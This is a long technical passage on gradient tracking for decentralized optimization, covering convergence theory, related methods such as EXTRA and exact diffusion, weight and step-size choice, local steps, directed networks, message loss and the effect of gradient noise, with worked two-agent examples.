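The tracker update is a rule from control engineering, with local gradients in place of sensor readings. In the original problem, a group of sensors takes readings that change over time, and each sensor has to estimate the current average of all the readings. In Zhu and Martínez's rule, from *Dynamic average consensus on synchronous communication networks* (2008), each sensor averages its estimate with its neighbours' estimates and then adds the latest change in its own reading. If every estimate starts at the sensor's own first reading, the estimates always add up to the same total as the readings.

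Restarting ordinary averaging each time the readings change works badly, as Kia, Van Scoy and colleagues (2019) show in *Tutorial on Dynamic Average Consensus*. They simulated six agents on a ring of one-way links, all measuring a sine wave whose frequency and phase changed at random. Restarted averaging did not have time to converge between samples, even with 20 rounds of communication for each, while the dynamic rule followed the average closely because it built on its earlier estimates. Some earlier optimisers restarted averaging after each gradient step and ran many rounds of it, but Qu and Li point out that the number of rounds has to keep growing as training goes on.

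The dynamic rule has its own error, which depends on how much the readings' changes differ. Suppose the two agents above track two readings, one that rises by 1 each round and one that stays fixed. Their estimates settle 1 above and 1 below the true average. If both readings rise by 1 each round, the error disappears. Zhu and Martínez showed more generally that the error stays bounded if the changes differ by a bounded amount and vanishes geometrically if they are equal. The error also vanishes if the readings stop changing, halving each round in this example.

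That last case is the relevant one for optimisation. The readings are now local gradients, which change only when the agents move, so they stop changing and the trackers become accurate as the agents settle. But the agents settle only if the trackers are accurate enough to begin with. Unlike sensor readings, the gradients depend on the estimates, because the estimates determine how the agents move. The consensus result alone therefore does not prove that the whole algorithm converges.

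### Convergence with exact gradients

Qu and Li proved that it does, under four assumptions:

- Each $f_i$ is $L$-smooth, which means that its gradient changes by at most $L$ times the distance moved.
- Each $f_i$ is $\mu$-strongly convex, which means that it curves upwards at least as much as a quadratic with curvature $\mu$.
- The network is connected with two-way links, every agent gives itself some weight, and the rows and columns of $W$ sum to one.
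- The gradients are exact, and the step size is fixed and small enough.

Each agent's parameters then converge linearly to the common optimum, meaning that the error after $t$ steps is at most a constant times $\rho^t$ for some $\rho<1$.

The proof follows three errors. Let $T$ be the distance of the trackers from the average gradient, $C$ the distance of the agents from their own average, and $D$ the distance of that average from the optimum, multiplied by $\sqrt n$ so that all three are on the same scale. For $\alpha<1/L$, they satisfy

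$$\begin{aligned}T^{+}&\le(\lambda+\alpha L)\,T+L(2+\alpha L)\,C+\alpha L^2D,\\ C^{+}&\le\lambda\,C+\alpha\,T,\\ D^{+}&\le(1-\alpha\mu)\,D+\alpha L\,C.\end{aligned}$$

Averaging shrinks $T$ and $C$ by the factor $\lambda$, and gradient descent shrinks $D$ by the factor $1-\alpha\mu$. The remaining terms describe how the errors increase one another. The trackers become inaccurate when the agents move, the agents drift apart when their trackers differ, and the average departs from gradient descent when the agents compute their gradients at different points. If $\alpha$ is small enough, this feedback is weaker than the shrinking, so all three errors go to zero.

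The right-hand side has no constant term because gradients enter the tracker update only as differences. Smoothness bounds each difference by a multiple of the distance between the points where the gradients are evaluated, and this distance goes to zero. The analysis of plain averaging contains the local gradients themselves, which do not go to zero, and only a shrinking step size removes them.

Nedić and colleagues prove linear convergence differently, by bounding four errors in a cycle. The distance from the optimum bounds the change in the gradients, which bounds the disagreement among trackers, which bounds the disagreement among parameters, which bounds the distance from the optimum. The step size appears in only one of these bounds, as a proportional factor, so reducing it brings the product of the four factors below one. This proof needs weaker assumptions, since only one of the $f_i$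 has to be strongly convex, as long as the others are convex and all are smooth. The network's links may also change over time if the network is connected over every window of some fixed length. The error can stall for a while, as agent 1's does in the first step of the example, or rise, but it stays below a bound that decreases geometrically.

The guaranteed speed is very pessimistic. Qu and Li give an explicit choice of step size and the rate that it guarantees:

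$$\alpha=\frac{\mu}{L^2}\Big(\frac{1-\lambda}{6}\Big)^2,\qquad \rho\le1-\frac12\Big(\frac{\mu}{L}\cdot\frac{1-\lambda}{6}\Big)^2.$$

For the two agents, $\mu=1$, $L=3$ and $\lambda=0.5$. The formula gives $\alpha\approx0.0008$ and a guaranteed reduction of about 0.04% per step. At that rate, a 100-fold reduction takes about 12,000 steps, whereas with $\alpha=0.1$ it took 18. The theorem is useful for proving that the bias is gone, but much less useful for choosing a step size.

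Qu and Li show that if the objectives are smooth and convex but not strongly convex, the gap in the objective falls as $1/t$, provided each agent reports the running average of its parameters. Ordinary gradient descent has the same rate with better constants.

### Why the agents need a memory

Qu and Li show that no algorithm can converge linearly for all smooth, strongly convex objectives if each agent's next value depends only on the current parameters in its neighbourhood and on its own current gradient multiplied by a step size. This rules out a broad class of alternatives that refine plain averaging without adding a second variable.

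Suppose the step size does not go to zero. An agent must stay at the common optimum even though its own gradient there can have any value, depending on the other agents' objectives. Its update therefore cannot depend on its gradient when the agents agree. But then agents with identical objectives that start together at the wrong point would never leave it, so the step size has to go to zero. Each step then covers a vanishing share of the remaining distance, and convergence is slower than linear.

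This result does not apply to the tracker, which carries information from earlier steps. In the example, agent 1 has nearly the same gradient at step 20 as it would have at the optimum, but its tracker is different, so it moves at step 20 and would stay still at the optimum.

### Non-convex objectives

Neural networks and most policies have non-convex objectives, for which a local method can at best be guaranteed to reach a stationary point, where the gradient of $f$ is zero. In *NEXT*, Di Lorenzo and Scutari (2016) proved that, with an algorithm built on the same tracker, the agents come to agree and every limit point of their average is stationary, if the step sizes shrink slowly enough that their sum is infinite but fast enough that the sum of their squares is finite.

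Gradient tracking also works with a fixed step size. Khan gives a bound in which the squared norm of the gradient of $f$ at the agents' parameters, averaged over the first $K$ steps, falls as $1/K$ when the gradients are exact. The corresponding bound for plain averaging has a term that does not fall with $K$ and is proportional to the largest heterogeneity anywhere in the parameter space. That quantity may well be infinite. Even for the two agents here, the local gradients differ by $|2x-12|$, which has no upper limit. Armacki, Cai and Sayed (2026), in *High-Probability Convergence in Decentralized Stochastic Optimization with Gradient Tracking*, also list the need for a bound on heterogeneity among the known weaknesses of plain averaging with non-convex objectives, and prove their results for tracking without assuming such a bound.

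Linear convergence survives in one important non-convex case, the Polyak–Łojasiewicz condition. This requires that

$$2\mu\,\big(f(x)-f^\star\big)\le\|\nabla f(x)\|^2,$$

where $f^\star$ is the lowest value of $f$. The gradient can then be small only where $f$ is nearly optimal, so every stationary point is a global minimum. Khan notes that only the common objective has to satisfy the condition, and the local ones need only be smooth.

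Without such a condition, the agents are guaranteed only to reach some stationary point, which could be a saddle point or a poor local optimum. Tracking removes the error that comes from averaging over a network, but the agents still face the difficulties a central learner would have with the same objective. All these results assume fixed local objectives, and the rates above also assume exact gradients. With sampled gradients and a fixed step size, the agents end up fluctuating around a solution instead of converging to it.

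### Who developed it

Several groups arrived at the method within about two years. Xu and colleagues presented Aug-DGM in 2015, in *Augmented distributed gradient methods for multi-agent optimization under uncoordinated constant stepsizes*. They wanted to let agents use different fixed step sizes and still reach the exact optimum. They proved convergence for convex objectives but gave no rate.

Di Lorenzo and Scutari independently developed NEXT for non-convex problems. Each agent minimises a convex approximation of its own objective plus a linear term for the other agents' objectives, and it uses the tracker to estimate the slope of that term. If the approximation is linear apart from a small quadratic term, the result is close to the update above. In one simulation, 30 sensors located three targets from very noisy distance measurements. NEXT sends twice as much per step as plain averaging,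 but it needed far fewer exchanges in total than plain averaging with shrinking steps to reach the same accuracy.

In 2016, Nedić and colleagues published the version given here, which they call DIGing, for distributed inexact gradient method with gradient tracking. Qu and Li published it separately the same year, and both groups proved that it converges linearly. Qu and Li also recommend the tracker as a component for other algorithms, since any method that uses the gradient of $f$ can use $y_i$ in its place. They conjectured that many such methods would be roughly as fast as their centralised versions, but a new combination still needs its own proof or test.

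### Averaging first or stepping first

As with plain averaging, agents can take the gradient step before they average:

$$x^{+}=W(x-\alpha y),\qquad y^{+}=W\big(y+\nabla f(x^{+})-\nabla f(x)\big).$$

This is Aug-DGM when all agents use the same step size. The order affects where the agents settle under plain averaging but not under tracking, because the arguments about the mean tracker and the resting point hold for both orders.

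The order affects how quickly new information spreads. If all agents communicate directly with each other and average exactly, the step-first version is identical to gradient descent on a central server. The average-first version differs because each agent adds its latest gradient change to its tracker without averaging it first, which moves the agents apart again.

Stepping first requires more rounds of communication, because each new gradient must go through two rounds of averaging before it affects the parameters. The second round can begin only when the first has finished. In the average-first version, each agent sends $x_i$ and $y_i$ together in one round. A mixed version, used in NEXT, steps first for the parameters and averages first for the trackers. It also needs only one round, in which each agent sends $x_i-\alpha y_i$ and $y_i$.

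### EXTRA and exact diffusion

Two related methods remove the same bias without an explicit tracker. They are easiest to compare with tracking after eliminating $y$ from the average-first update. Writing $x^{k}$ for the parameters at step $k$ and $g^{k}$ for the local gradients there, Nedić and colleagues obtain

$$x^{k+2}=2Wx^{k+1}-W^2x^{k}-\alpha\,(g^{k+1}-g^{k}).$$

Alghunaim and Yuan (2022), in *A Unified and Refined Convergence Analysis for Non-Convex Decentralized Learning*, write the other two methods in the same style. EXTRA, which predates DIGing, is

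$$x^{k+2}=W(2x^{k+1}-x^{k})-\alpha\,(g^{k+1}-g^{k}),$$

and exact diffusion, also known as D², takes the gradient step before averaging:

$$x^{k+2}=W\big(2x^{k+1}-x^{k}-\alpha\,(g^{k+1}-g^{k})\big).$$

Both begin with one ordinary step of plain averaging, in the matching order. The only difference between EXTRA and average-first tracking is that EXTRA has $W$ where tracking has $W^2$. Since $W^2$ mixes values from two links away, tracking has to send a second vector, while EXTRA and exact diffusion send one. For the two agents at $\alpha=0.1$, all of them are about equally fast:

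| Method | Vectors sent per step | Long-run reduction in error per step |
|---|---|---|
| Tracking, average first | 2 | 22% |
| Tracking, step first | 2, in separate rounds | 21% |
| EXTRA | 1 | 21% |
| Exact diffusion | 1 | 20% |

Plain averaging puts only a finite penalty on disagreement between agents, and all of these methods can also be read as ways to fix this. They add a running total of past disagreement, which keeps growing until the agents agree and then exactly offsets each agent's local gradient. In optimisation terms, this total is a Lagrange multiplier for the constraint that the agents agree. Jakovetić (2017) analysed such methods in one framework and found that a major difference between them is how much weight they give to an earlier gradient with respect to this multiplier.

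EXTRA and exact diffusion send one vector per message instead of two, so they are often the better choice on a fixed network with two-way links and symmetric weights. Qu and Li also acknowledge that the known step-size limit for EXTRA depends only on smoothness, while theirs depends on the network too. But EXTRA places stricter conditions on the weights. In the form above, it becomes unstable if $W$ has an eigenvalue of −1/3 or lower, and a ring of twenty agents with Metropolis weights has an eigenvalue of exactly −1/3. Replacing $W$ with the average of $W$ and the identity matrix solves this, but the agents then mix more slowly. Tracking with a small step size only needs eigenvalues above −1, and its guarantees extend to asymmetric weights and changing links. It also gives each agent an explicit estimate of the average gradient, which the agent can pass to another optimiser or use to decide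 when to stop.

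## Setting weights, step size and communication

Gradient tracking requires a mixing matrix, a step size and a communication schedule. The matrix weights are set first because they determine the spectral gap, which limits the step size and the schedule.

### Metropolis weights from local information

With Metropolis weights, each agent can work out its own row of $W$ once its neighbours have told it how many neighbours they have. Take four agents in a path, with 1, 2, 2 and 1 neighbours. All three links get a weight of 1/3:

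$$W=\begin{pmatrix}2/3&1/3&0&0\\1/3&1/3&1/3&0\\0&1/3&1/3&1/3\\0&0&1/3&2/3\end{pmatrix}.$$

Both ends of a link compute the same weight, so $W$ is symmetric and its columns sum to one. Here $\lambda\approx0.805$, and the agents need up to 22 rounds to cut their disagreement by a factor of 100. Adding a link between agents 1 and 4 would turn the path into a ring, make every weight 1/3 and lower $\lambda$ to 1/3, so 5 rounds would be enough.

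If links appear or disappear during training, the agents have to recompute their weights, and both ends of a link must switch in the same round. If agent 2 still uses 1/3 for its link to agent 3 while agent 3 already uses 1/4, the columns of the weight matrix no longer sum to one, and the trackers' average shifts in that round.

### How the network limits the step size

On a slow network, a disagreement lasts for about $1/(1-\lambda)$ rounds. Gradient tracking has two disagreements, one between parameters and one between trackers, and each increases the other. In Qu and Li's inequalities, a tracker error $T$ builds up a parameter disagreement of about $\alpha T/(1-\lambda)$, and a parameter disagreement $C$ builds up a tracker error of about $2LC/(1-\lambda)$. One pass through this loop multiplies the error by $2\alpha L/(1-\lambda)^2$, which must be less than one. The guaranteed step size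 is therefore of order $(1-\lambda)^2/L$. *Robust Decentralized Optimization under Node Failures via Adaptive Regularization* (Kuruzov and Murzina, 2026) also uses a step size of this order.

The actual step-size limit depends on the local objectives. Replacing $f_1$ in the two-agent example with $-\tfrac12x^2$, which curves downwards, still leaves the common objective convex, with its optimum at 6. If the agents give each other a weight of 0.25, the spectral gap is 0.5 and tracking diverges for step sizes above about 0.41. If the weight is 0.025, the gap is 0.05 and the limit is about 0.046. Here the limit falls roughly in proportion to the gap rather than its square.

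With the original convex $f_1$ and a weight of 0.025, tracking still converges at $\alpha=0.1$, but the error shrinks by only 1.1% a step, compared with 2.2% at $\alpha=0.01$. With the larger step size, each agent soon reaches a point where its own tracker is almost zero and carries little information to its neighbours. A smaller step size can therefore be faster on a poorly connected network.

For 16 agents with Metropolis weights, the choice of network makes a large difference:

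| Network | Links | $\lambda$ | Spectral gap | Rounds to cut disagreement 100 times | Squared gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ring | 16 | 0.949 | 0.051 | 89 | 0.0026 |
| 4 × 4 grid | 24 | 0.869 | 0.131 | 33 | 0.017 |
| Complete graph | 120 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The grid has only 50% more links than the ring, but its guaranteed step size is almost seven times as large. The difference grows with the number of agents, because doubling that number cuts the spectral gap to about a quarter on a large ring and to about half on a large grid. One reasonable way to choose a step size is to take one that works with a central server, multiply it by the spectral gap, and try values above and below the result. Multiplying by the squared gap instead gives a cautious lower end for the search.

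### What each step costs

With tracking, each agent sends every neighbour two vectors per step instead of one and stores two extra vectors. For a model with a million 32-bit parameters, each vector takes up 4 MB. An agent on a ring has two neighbours, so it sends 16 MB per step instead of 8 MB. An agent in a complete graph of 16 has 15 neighbours, so it sends 120 MB instead of 60 MB. The extra storage is 8 MB in both cases.

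Ridgley, Freeman and Lynch (2023), in *Self-Healing First-Order Distributed Optimization with Packet Loss*, note that methods sending two vectors per step converge no faster in the worst case than the best methods that send one. Plain averaging could also use the same traffic for a second round of averaging, so a fair test gives gradient tracking and plain averaging equal communication.

### Several local steps between messages

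An obvious way to save messages is to take several gradient steps between them. Under plain averaging this makes the bias worse, because the agents drift towards their private optima in the meantime. K-GT, which Liu, Lin and colleagues (2023) introduced in *Decentralized Gradient Tracking with Local Steps*, prevents the drift by adding a correction $c_i$ to each agent's gradient. In every round, agent $i$ does the following:

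1. It takes $K$ local steps, $x_i\leftarrow x_i-\alpha(\nabla f_i(x_i)+c_i)$, with $c_i$ fixed.
2. It computes its average direction over those steps, $z_i=(x_i^{\text{start}}-x_i^{\text{end}})/(K\alpha)$.
3. It exchanges parameters and directions with its neighbours, and updates the correction to $c_i-z_i+\sum_j w_{ij}z_j$.
4. It sets its parameters to $\sum_j w_{ij}(x_j^{\text{start}}-\beta K\alpha z_j)$, where $\beta$ is a second step size. With $\beta=1$, this is the average of the neighbours' final parameters.

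The correction rises if the neighbourhood's average direction was larger than the agent's, and falls if it was smaller. If the corrections sum to zero at the start, they always do, so they don't affect the network average directly. At the common optimum, each correction cancels the agent's own gradient. For the two agents with gradients 3 and −3 there, the corrections are −3 and 3, and both agents stay in place however many local steps they take. With $K=1$, K-GT is the version of ordinary gradient tracking that updates the parameters before averaging them, but averages the trackers before updating them.

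Running gradient tracking but skipping most of its messages also uses a fixed correction between rounds. But that correction comes from a single sampled gradient, whereas K-GT's correction is less noisy because it averages $K$ of them.

For smooth non-convex objectives, Liu and colleagues proved that the average squared gradient norm falls to $\epsilon$ after a number of rounds of order

$$L\left(\frac{\sigma^2}{nK\epsilon^2}+\frac{\sigma}{p^2\sqrt K\,\epsilon^{3/2}}+\frac{1}{p^2\epsilon}\right),$$

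where $p=1-\lambda^2$ for a fixed symmetric $W$. Only the two noise terms shrink with $K$. With exact gradients, the theorem promises no saving at all, because the local step size it requires is proportional to $1/K$, so the agents move no further per round. The bound is also free of heterogeneity only if the corrections start at the right values, which takes one round of exact averaging over the whole network. In the experiments the corrections started at zero, and this worked well.

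In the first experiment, ten agents on a ring solved a noisy least-squares problem. Raising $K$ from 1 to 20 cut the rounds needed from about 2,000 to about 100 at every level of heterogeneity. Plain averaging ended further from the optimum as heterogeneity or $K$ increased. However, all runs used a step size of 0.001, about a hundredth of the inverse of the largest local curvature, so the runs with $K=1$ could have gone faster with a larger step. Gradient tracking with one step per round along the sum of 20 sampled gradients did about as well as K-GT, with the same communication and the same number of gradients.

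The second experiment trained a small image classifier on handwritten digits, with each agent holding images of only one or two of the ten digits. K-GT was more accurate than plain averaging, especially with one digit per agent, but local steps reduced communication by less than a factor of $K$ and lowered accuracy somewhat. No method fully matched the accuracy reached when the images were divided among the agents at random.

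Wu and Sun asked whether local steps still help once noise is out of the picture. They studied tracking with exact gradients and a strongly convex common objective, and let $\delta$ bound how far the local curvatures differ from the average curvature. Up to logarithmic factors, the number of rounds is of order

$$\frac{L}{\mu K}+\frac{\delta}{\mu(1-\lambda)}+\frac{\lambda}{(1-\lambda)^2}\cdot\frac{L+\delta}{\mu}.$$

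Local steps reduce only the first term. They stop being useful at about

$$K^\star=\min\left\{\frac{L(1-\lambda)}{\delta},\;\frac{L}{L+\delta}\cdot\frac{(1-\lambda)^2}{\lambda}\right\}.$$

This condition is strict. With $\lambda=0.1$ and $\delta=L/10$, it allows about 7 local steps, but with $\delta=L$ on the same network it allows fewer than one. It also allows fewer than one on the ring or the grid of 16 agents, even when all curvatures are equal. The formula ignores constant factors, but experiments with 20 agents and up to 50 local steps agreed with it. In those experiments, local steps saved many messages on well-connected random graphs but did not help on one with $\lambda=0.97$.

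The twentyfold saving on a ring of ten agents, where $\lambda\approx0.87$, seems to contradict this, but the difference is probably due to the step size. Wu and Sun chose the fastest step size for each $K$, so extra local steps did not have to make up for one that was too small. Local steps are therefore worth trying when gradient noise forces the agents to use small steps, though a larger batch per message is simpler and worth testing first.

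Wu and Sun found that plain averaging with local steps can need less communication than tracking when the agents share a minimiser, as in linear regression with more parameters than data. This happens if the agents' losses have similar curvature and the network is poorly connected.

### One-way links

If agent 1 can send messages to agent 2 but cannot receive them from it, the agents cannot use Metropolis weights. Each agent can still make the weights on the messages it receives sum to one, so every row of the weight matrix sums to one. If it knows how many agents receive its messages, it can instead divide what it sends into shares that sum to one, so every column does. Making both the rows and the columns sum to one requires extra coordination.

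Suppose agent 1 sends to agents 2 and 3, agent 2 sends to agent 3, and agent 3 sends to agent 1. They hold the values 0, 3 and 9.

| | Agent 1 | Agent 2 | Agent 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | 3 | 9 | 12 |
| One round, each averaging what it receives | 4.5 | 1.5 | 4 | 10 |
| One round, each dividing what it holds | 4.5 | 1.5 | 6 | 12 |
| Many rounds of dividing | 4 | 2.67 | 5.33 | 12 |
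| Weights after many rounds of dividing | 1 | 0.67 | 1.33 | 3 |
| Value divided by weight | 4 | 4 | 4 | |

When agents average the values they receive, the total changes, so the trackers no longer add up to the sum of the local gradients. Splitting each agent's value among its recipients preserves the total but leaves the agents with unequal shares of it. Push-sum corrects for this by giving each agent a weight that starts at 1 and is split in the same way. The weight measures the agent's share, so dividing the agent's value by it recovers the true average. Push-sum versions of gradient tracking apply this correction to the parameters, while the trackers only need to keep their total.

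The other fix is the AB method, which mixes the parameters with a matrix $R$ whose rows sum to one and the trackers with a matrix $C$ whose columns sum to one. The trackers then approach different multiples of the average gradient, which amounts to giving the agents different step sizes. The optimum is still a fixed point, because the average gradient is zero there and so is every multiple of it.

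Bo and Wang (2026), in *Provably Convergent Decentralized Optimization over Directed Graphs under Generalized Smoothness*, added gradient clipping to this scheme. Clipping limits the length of a step when a gradient is very large. Their parameter update is

$$x_i^{+}=\sum_j R_{ij}x_j-\alpha\min\left\{1,\frac{c_0}{\|y_i\|}\right\}y_i,$$

where $c_0$ is the clipping threshold. The tracker update stays as it was, so the trackers keep their total. It matters that the method clips the tracker and not the local gradient. In the line of three agents, the gradients at the optimum are 4, 1 and −5. Clipping them at 2 gives 2, 1 and −2, which no longer sum to zero and would push the agents away. The trackers there are all zero, so clipping does not affect them.

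Bo and Wang's analysis allows curvature to grow in proportion to the gradient, which standard smoothness rules out, and lets heterogeneity grow with the gradient too. They proved that clipped gradient tracking finds a point with gradient norm at most $\epsilon$ in a number of steps of order $1/\epsilon^2$, the same as for a central learner. In a test with five agents and a steep regularisation term, unclipped tracking diverged in the first few steps, while the clipped version descended smoothly. Both used the same step size, so a smaller one might also have prevented the divergence. The theorem assumes exact gradients and a threshold that shrinks with the planned number of steps, whereas the experiments used sampled gradients and fixed thresholds of 5 and 10. The clipped method also did best when the five agents trained an image classifier, but their data were evenly spread, so this did not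 test strong heterogeneity.

### Wrong starts, lost messages and departures

The update never corrects an error in the trackers' mean, as in the example of the two agents that started with zero trackers. If the mean tracker is too high by $e$, the agents settle where the mean gradient is $-e$ instead of zero.

A single lost message has the same effect. When the two agents start correctly, agent 1 should receive a quarter of agent 2's tracker, or −3, in the first step. If that message is lost and agent 1 substitutes its own tracker, which is 0, the mean tracker stays 1.5 too high from then on, and the agents agree on 2.25 instead of 3. If the message is lost at step 10 instead, they agree on about 3.02, because the trackers are small and close together by then.

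In *ADMM-Tracking Gradient for Distributed Optimization over Asynchronous and Unreliable Networks*, Carnevale, Bastianello and colleagues (2023) trace the problem to averaging, which leaves any error in the mean unchanged. Small errors from rounding messages to save bandwidth can therefore add up and cause a slow drift.

The failure is easy to miss because the agents agree and their trackers go to zero, just as in a successful run. Averaging $y_i-g_i$ over the network can reveal it, where $g_i$ is the last gradient that agent $i$ added to its tracker. This average should be zero up to rounding at every step, even when gradients are sampled. In a simulation, it can be computed from a central log, and deployed agents can estimate it with a few rounds of ordinary averaging.

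To repair the error, every agent resets its tracker to $g_i$ in the same round. The agents only need to agree on the step number, so they can schedule the reset in advance. After a reset, the trackers are local gradients again and the agents move apart for a while, so frequent resets would undo much of the benefit of tracking.

Agents can prevent some errors. If the agents at both ends of a link detect a failed exchange, each can substitute its own values for the missing ones, which keeps the row and column sums correct for that round. When an agent's data or rewards change, it should subtract the gradient it stored rather than recompute the old gradient under the new objective, because its tracker contains the stored gradient.

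On unreliable networks, other averaging rules are safer. A push-sum variant stores extra variables for each link, so a later message can make up for a lost one. Carnevale and colleagues replace the averaging with a rule based on ADMM, an optimisation method that keeps a separate variable for each neighbour. For a strongly convex common objective, they prove linear convergence even when messages are lost and agents update at different times. Unlike push-sum, the ADMM rule also tolerates rounding. On a ring, they count one averaging variable per agent for the ordinary rule, eight for push-sum and two for ADMM. However, their method has four parameters to tune.

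Ridgley and colleagues instead designed a method that recovers from any starting point and sends only one vector per step. One of its internal variables grows steadily for as long as the method runs, which could cause numerical problems in very long runs. They computed convergence rates for messages lost independently on each link, but only in small one-way rings.

Departures need more care, because a departing agent's tracker is lost. Suppose agent 2 disappears at step 10 of the earlier run, when agent 1 has a gradient of 2.68 and a tracker of −0.92. Agent 1's tracker then stays 3.60 below its gradient, so agent 1 settles at 3.60 instead of its own optimum, 0, or the common one, 3. If agent 2 sends its tracker, −0.56, and its gradient, −4.16, before leaving, agent 1 can subtract the gradient from the tracker and add the result, 3.60, to its own tracker. Agent 1's tracker then equals its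 gradient, 2.68, and agent 1 converges to 0.

Whether 0 is the right answer depends on whether agent 2's objective should still count. The objective of a robot that left because its task was finished should not, but forgetting that of a failed server whose data still matter causes a lasting bias. For the second case, Kuruzov and Murzina have the departing agent send a neighbour a quadratic approximation of its objective, which the neighbour adds to its own. For strongly convex objectives, the remaining error is small if the agent leaves late, when its parameters are close to the optimum. If it leaves early and the curvature of its objective varies by more than about a factor of three, forgetting the objective causes less error than using a poor approximation.

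### Choosing weights to suit the data

Better weights may remove most of the bias, which is worth checking before adding a second vector. Suppose three kinds of data repeat in order around a ring, and each agent gives a weight of 1/3 to itself and to each neighbour. Every neighbourhood then contains one agent of each kind, so its average gradient equals the global average. If the agents took the gradient step first and then did plain averaging, they would stay at the common optimum without a tracker.

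*Data-heterogeneity-aware Mixing for Decentralized Learning* (2022) turns this into an algorithm. The agents occasionally compress their gradients into short random summaries and share them with the whole network. They then solve a small optimisation problem to find the weights on existing links that bring each neighbourhood's average gradient closest to the global one. Between these updates, they run plain averaging, alternating these weights with Metropolis weights.

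With 16 agents on a ring and very uneven data, this raised accuracy on the CIFAR-10 image benchmark from 77.5% with Metropolis weights to 80.8%. Choosing weights to maximise the spectral gap instead gave 79.1%. These differences are not much larger than the variation between runs, but the gain on the larger ImageNet benchmark, from 53.2% to 55.1%, is clearer. The comparison did not include gradient tracking. Exact diffusion, which removes the same bias, reached only 49.7% on CIFAR-10, against 74.7% for plain averaging without momentum.

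Sharing the summaries adds little traffic, because summaries of 100 numbers, shared every 100 steps, worked almost as well as summaries of 1,000. But each agent needs a way to get its summary to all the others, and the weights can balance only the gradients within a neighbourhood. In the line of three agents, agent 1 receives information only from agent 2. Their gradients at the optimum are 4 and 1, so no weighted average of them is zero.

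## Estimating whether noise will hide the gain

Most of the convergence results so far assume exact gradients. An agent that samples its data instead uses $g_i=\nabla f_i(x_i)+\varepsilon_i$, where the noise $\varepsilon_i$ has mean zero and variance $\sigma^2$. Gradient tracking still removes the consensus bias, but not the noise. If the noise is much larger than the bias, results will be similar with and without tracking.

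### How noise moves through the tracker

With sampled gradients, the tracker update becomes $y^{+}=Wy+g^{+}-g$. The mean tracker still equals the mean of the agents' latest gradients. *Distributed Stochastic Gradient Tracking Methods* (Pu and Nedić, 2018) shows that the mean tracker's variance around the mean true gradient is at most $\sigma^2/n$, the same bound as for a central server averaging $n$ independent samples. Noise doesn't build up in this mean because each agent adds its noise at one step and subtracts it at the next.

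The cancellation works only if the agent subtracts the stored gradient. If it recomputes its old gradient on a fresh batch, it subtracts different noise from what it added, and the mean tracker drifts at random. The drift's variance grows by $2\sigma^2/n$ per step. With two agents and $\sigma=1$, the drift has a standard deviation of 10 after 100 steps. For comparison, the local gradients at the optimum in the two-agent example are 3 and −3.

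Individual trackers keep some of the noise. Suppose agent 2 in that example draws a gradient that is 4 too high, ignoring all other noise and the agents' movement. The tracker errors are then 0 and 4. In the next round, averaging changes them to 1 and 3, and agent 2 subtracts its old noise of 4, which leaves 1 and −1. The mean is correct again, but the individual trackers are not, because agent 2 subtracted all of the noise after passing part of it to agent 1. The remaining errors halve every round. If the agents give each other a weight of 0.025 instead of 0.25, the remaining errors are only 0.1 and −0.1, but they take about 14 rounds to halve.

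A tracker is therefore no less noisy than a local gradient. If the two agents kept their parameters fixed and continued sampling, each tracker would have a variance of about $1.17\sigma^2$, slightly more than that of a single local gradient. The tracker's direction is correct on average over many steps. Reducing the noise requires larger batches or some form of averaging over time.

### The two agents with noisy gradients

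Add independent noise of variance $\sigma^2$ to each agent's gradient, with $\alpha=0.1$ and weights of 0.75 and 0.25 as before. Under plain averaging, let $e$ be the agents' distances from their resting points. Then

$$e^{+}=Me-\alpha\varepsilon,\qquad M=\begin{pmatrix}0.65&0.25\\0.25&0.45\end{pmatrix}.$$

Each step adds $\alpha^2\sigma^2$ to each agent's variance, while $M$ shrinks the variance that is already there. These effects eventually balance, so the covariance $S$ satisfies $S=MSM+\alpha^2\sigma^2I$, which gives $S=\alpha^2\sigma^2(I-M^2)^{-1}$. The agents' average variance is then $0.0206\sigma^2$. The resting points, 2.31 and 3.23, add a mean squared bias of 0.266.

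For tracking, it helps to separate the latest noise from the tracker by writing $z=y-\varepsilon$. The updates become

$$x^{+}=Wx-\alpha z-\alpha\varepsilon,\qquad z^{+}=Wz+(W-I)\varepsilon+\nabla f(x^{+})-\nabla f(x).$$

Solving the same balance of variances numerically for $x$ and $z$ together gives a mean squared error of $0.0200\sigma^2$ per agent and no bias. Error in the network average contributes $0.0142\sigma^2$ of this, and disagreement between the agents contributes $0.0058\sigma^2$. A central server using the average of the two sampled gradients would have an error of $0.0139\sigma^2$, so tracking brings the network average's error close to the lowest achievable at this step size.

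| Step size | $\sigma$ | Error, plain averaging | Error, tracking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1 | 0.287 | 0.020 |
| 0.1 | 10 | 2.33 | 2.00 |
| 0.01 | 1 | 0.0056 | 0.0013 |
| 0.01 | 10 | 0.138 | 0.132 |

With the larger step size, tracking cuts the error by a factor of 14 when $\sigma=1$ but by only 14% when $\sigma=10$, which would be hard to see in a handful of training runs. Smaller steps make the gain even harder to see, because the squared bias falls with the square of the step size, while the noise error falls only in proportion to it.

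At $\alpha=0.1$, bias and noise contribute equally to plain averaging's error when $\sigma\approx3.6$. Larger batches reduce the noise, which can make tracking worthwhile. If $\sigma=10$ for one sample, a batch of eight lowers the error to 0.52 under plain averaging and 0.25 under tracking.

### When tracking adds noise

The weight between the agents changes both parts of the error. At $\alpha=0.1$, with averaging first in both methods:

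| Weight | $\lambda$ | Plain averaging | Tracking | Plain, $\sigma=10$ | Tracking, $\sigma=10$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | $0.085+0.0198\sigma^2$ | $0.0281\sigma^2$ | 2.06 | 2.81 |
| 0.25 | 0.5 | $0.266+0.0206\sigma^2$ | $0.0200\sigma^2$ | 2.33 | 2.00 |
| 0.025 | 0.95 | $2.81+0.0310\sigma^2$ | $0.0279\sigma^2$ | 5.91 | 2.79 |

When the two agents average exactly, tracking is worse than plain averaging for any $\sigma$ above about 3.2. On the poorly connected pair, tracking halves the error even at $\sigma=10$.

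A calculation for small steps shows where the difference comes from. For a symmetric $W$, each eigenvalue $\lambda_k$ other than the 1 that corresponds to agreement adds a term to the consensus error caused by noise. The terms are

$$\text{plain: }\frac{\alpha^2\sigma^2}{n}\cdot\frac{1}{(1-\lambda_k)(1+\lambda_k)},\qquad \text{tracking: }\frac{\alpha^2\sigma^2}{n}\cdot\frac{2}{(1-\lambda_k)(1+\lambda_k)^3}.$$

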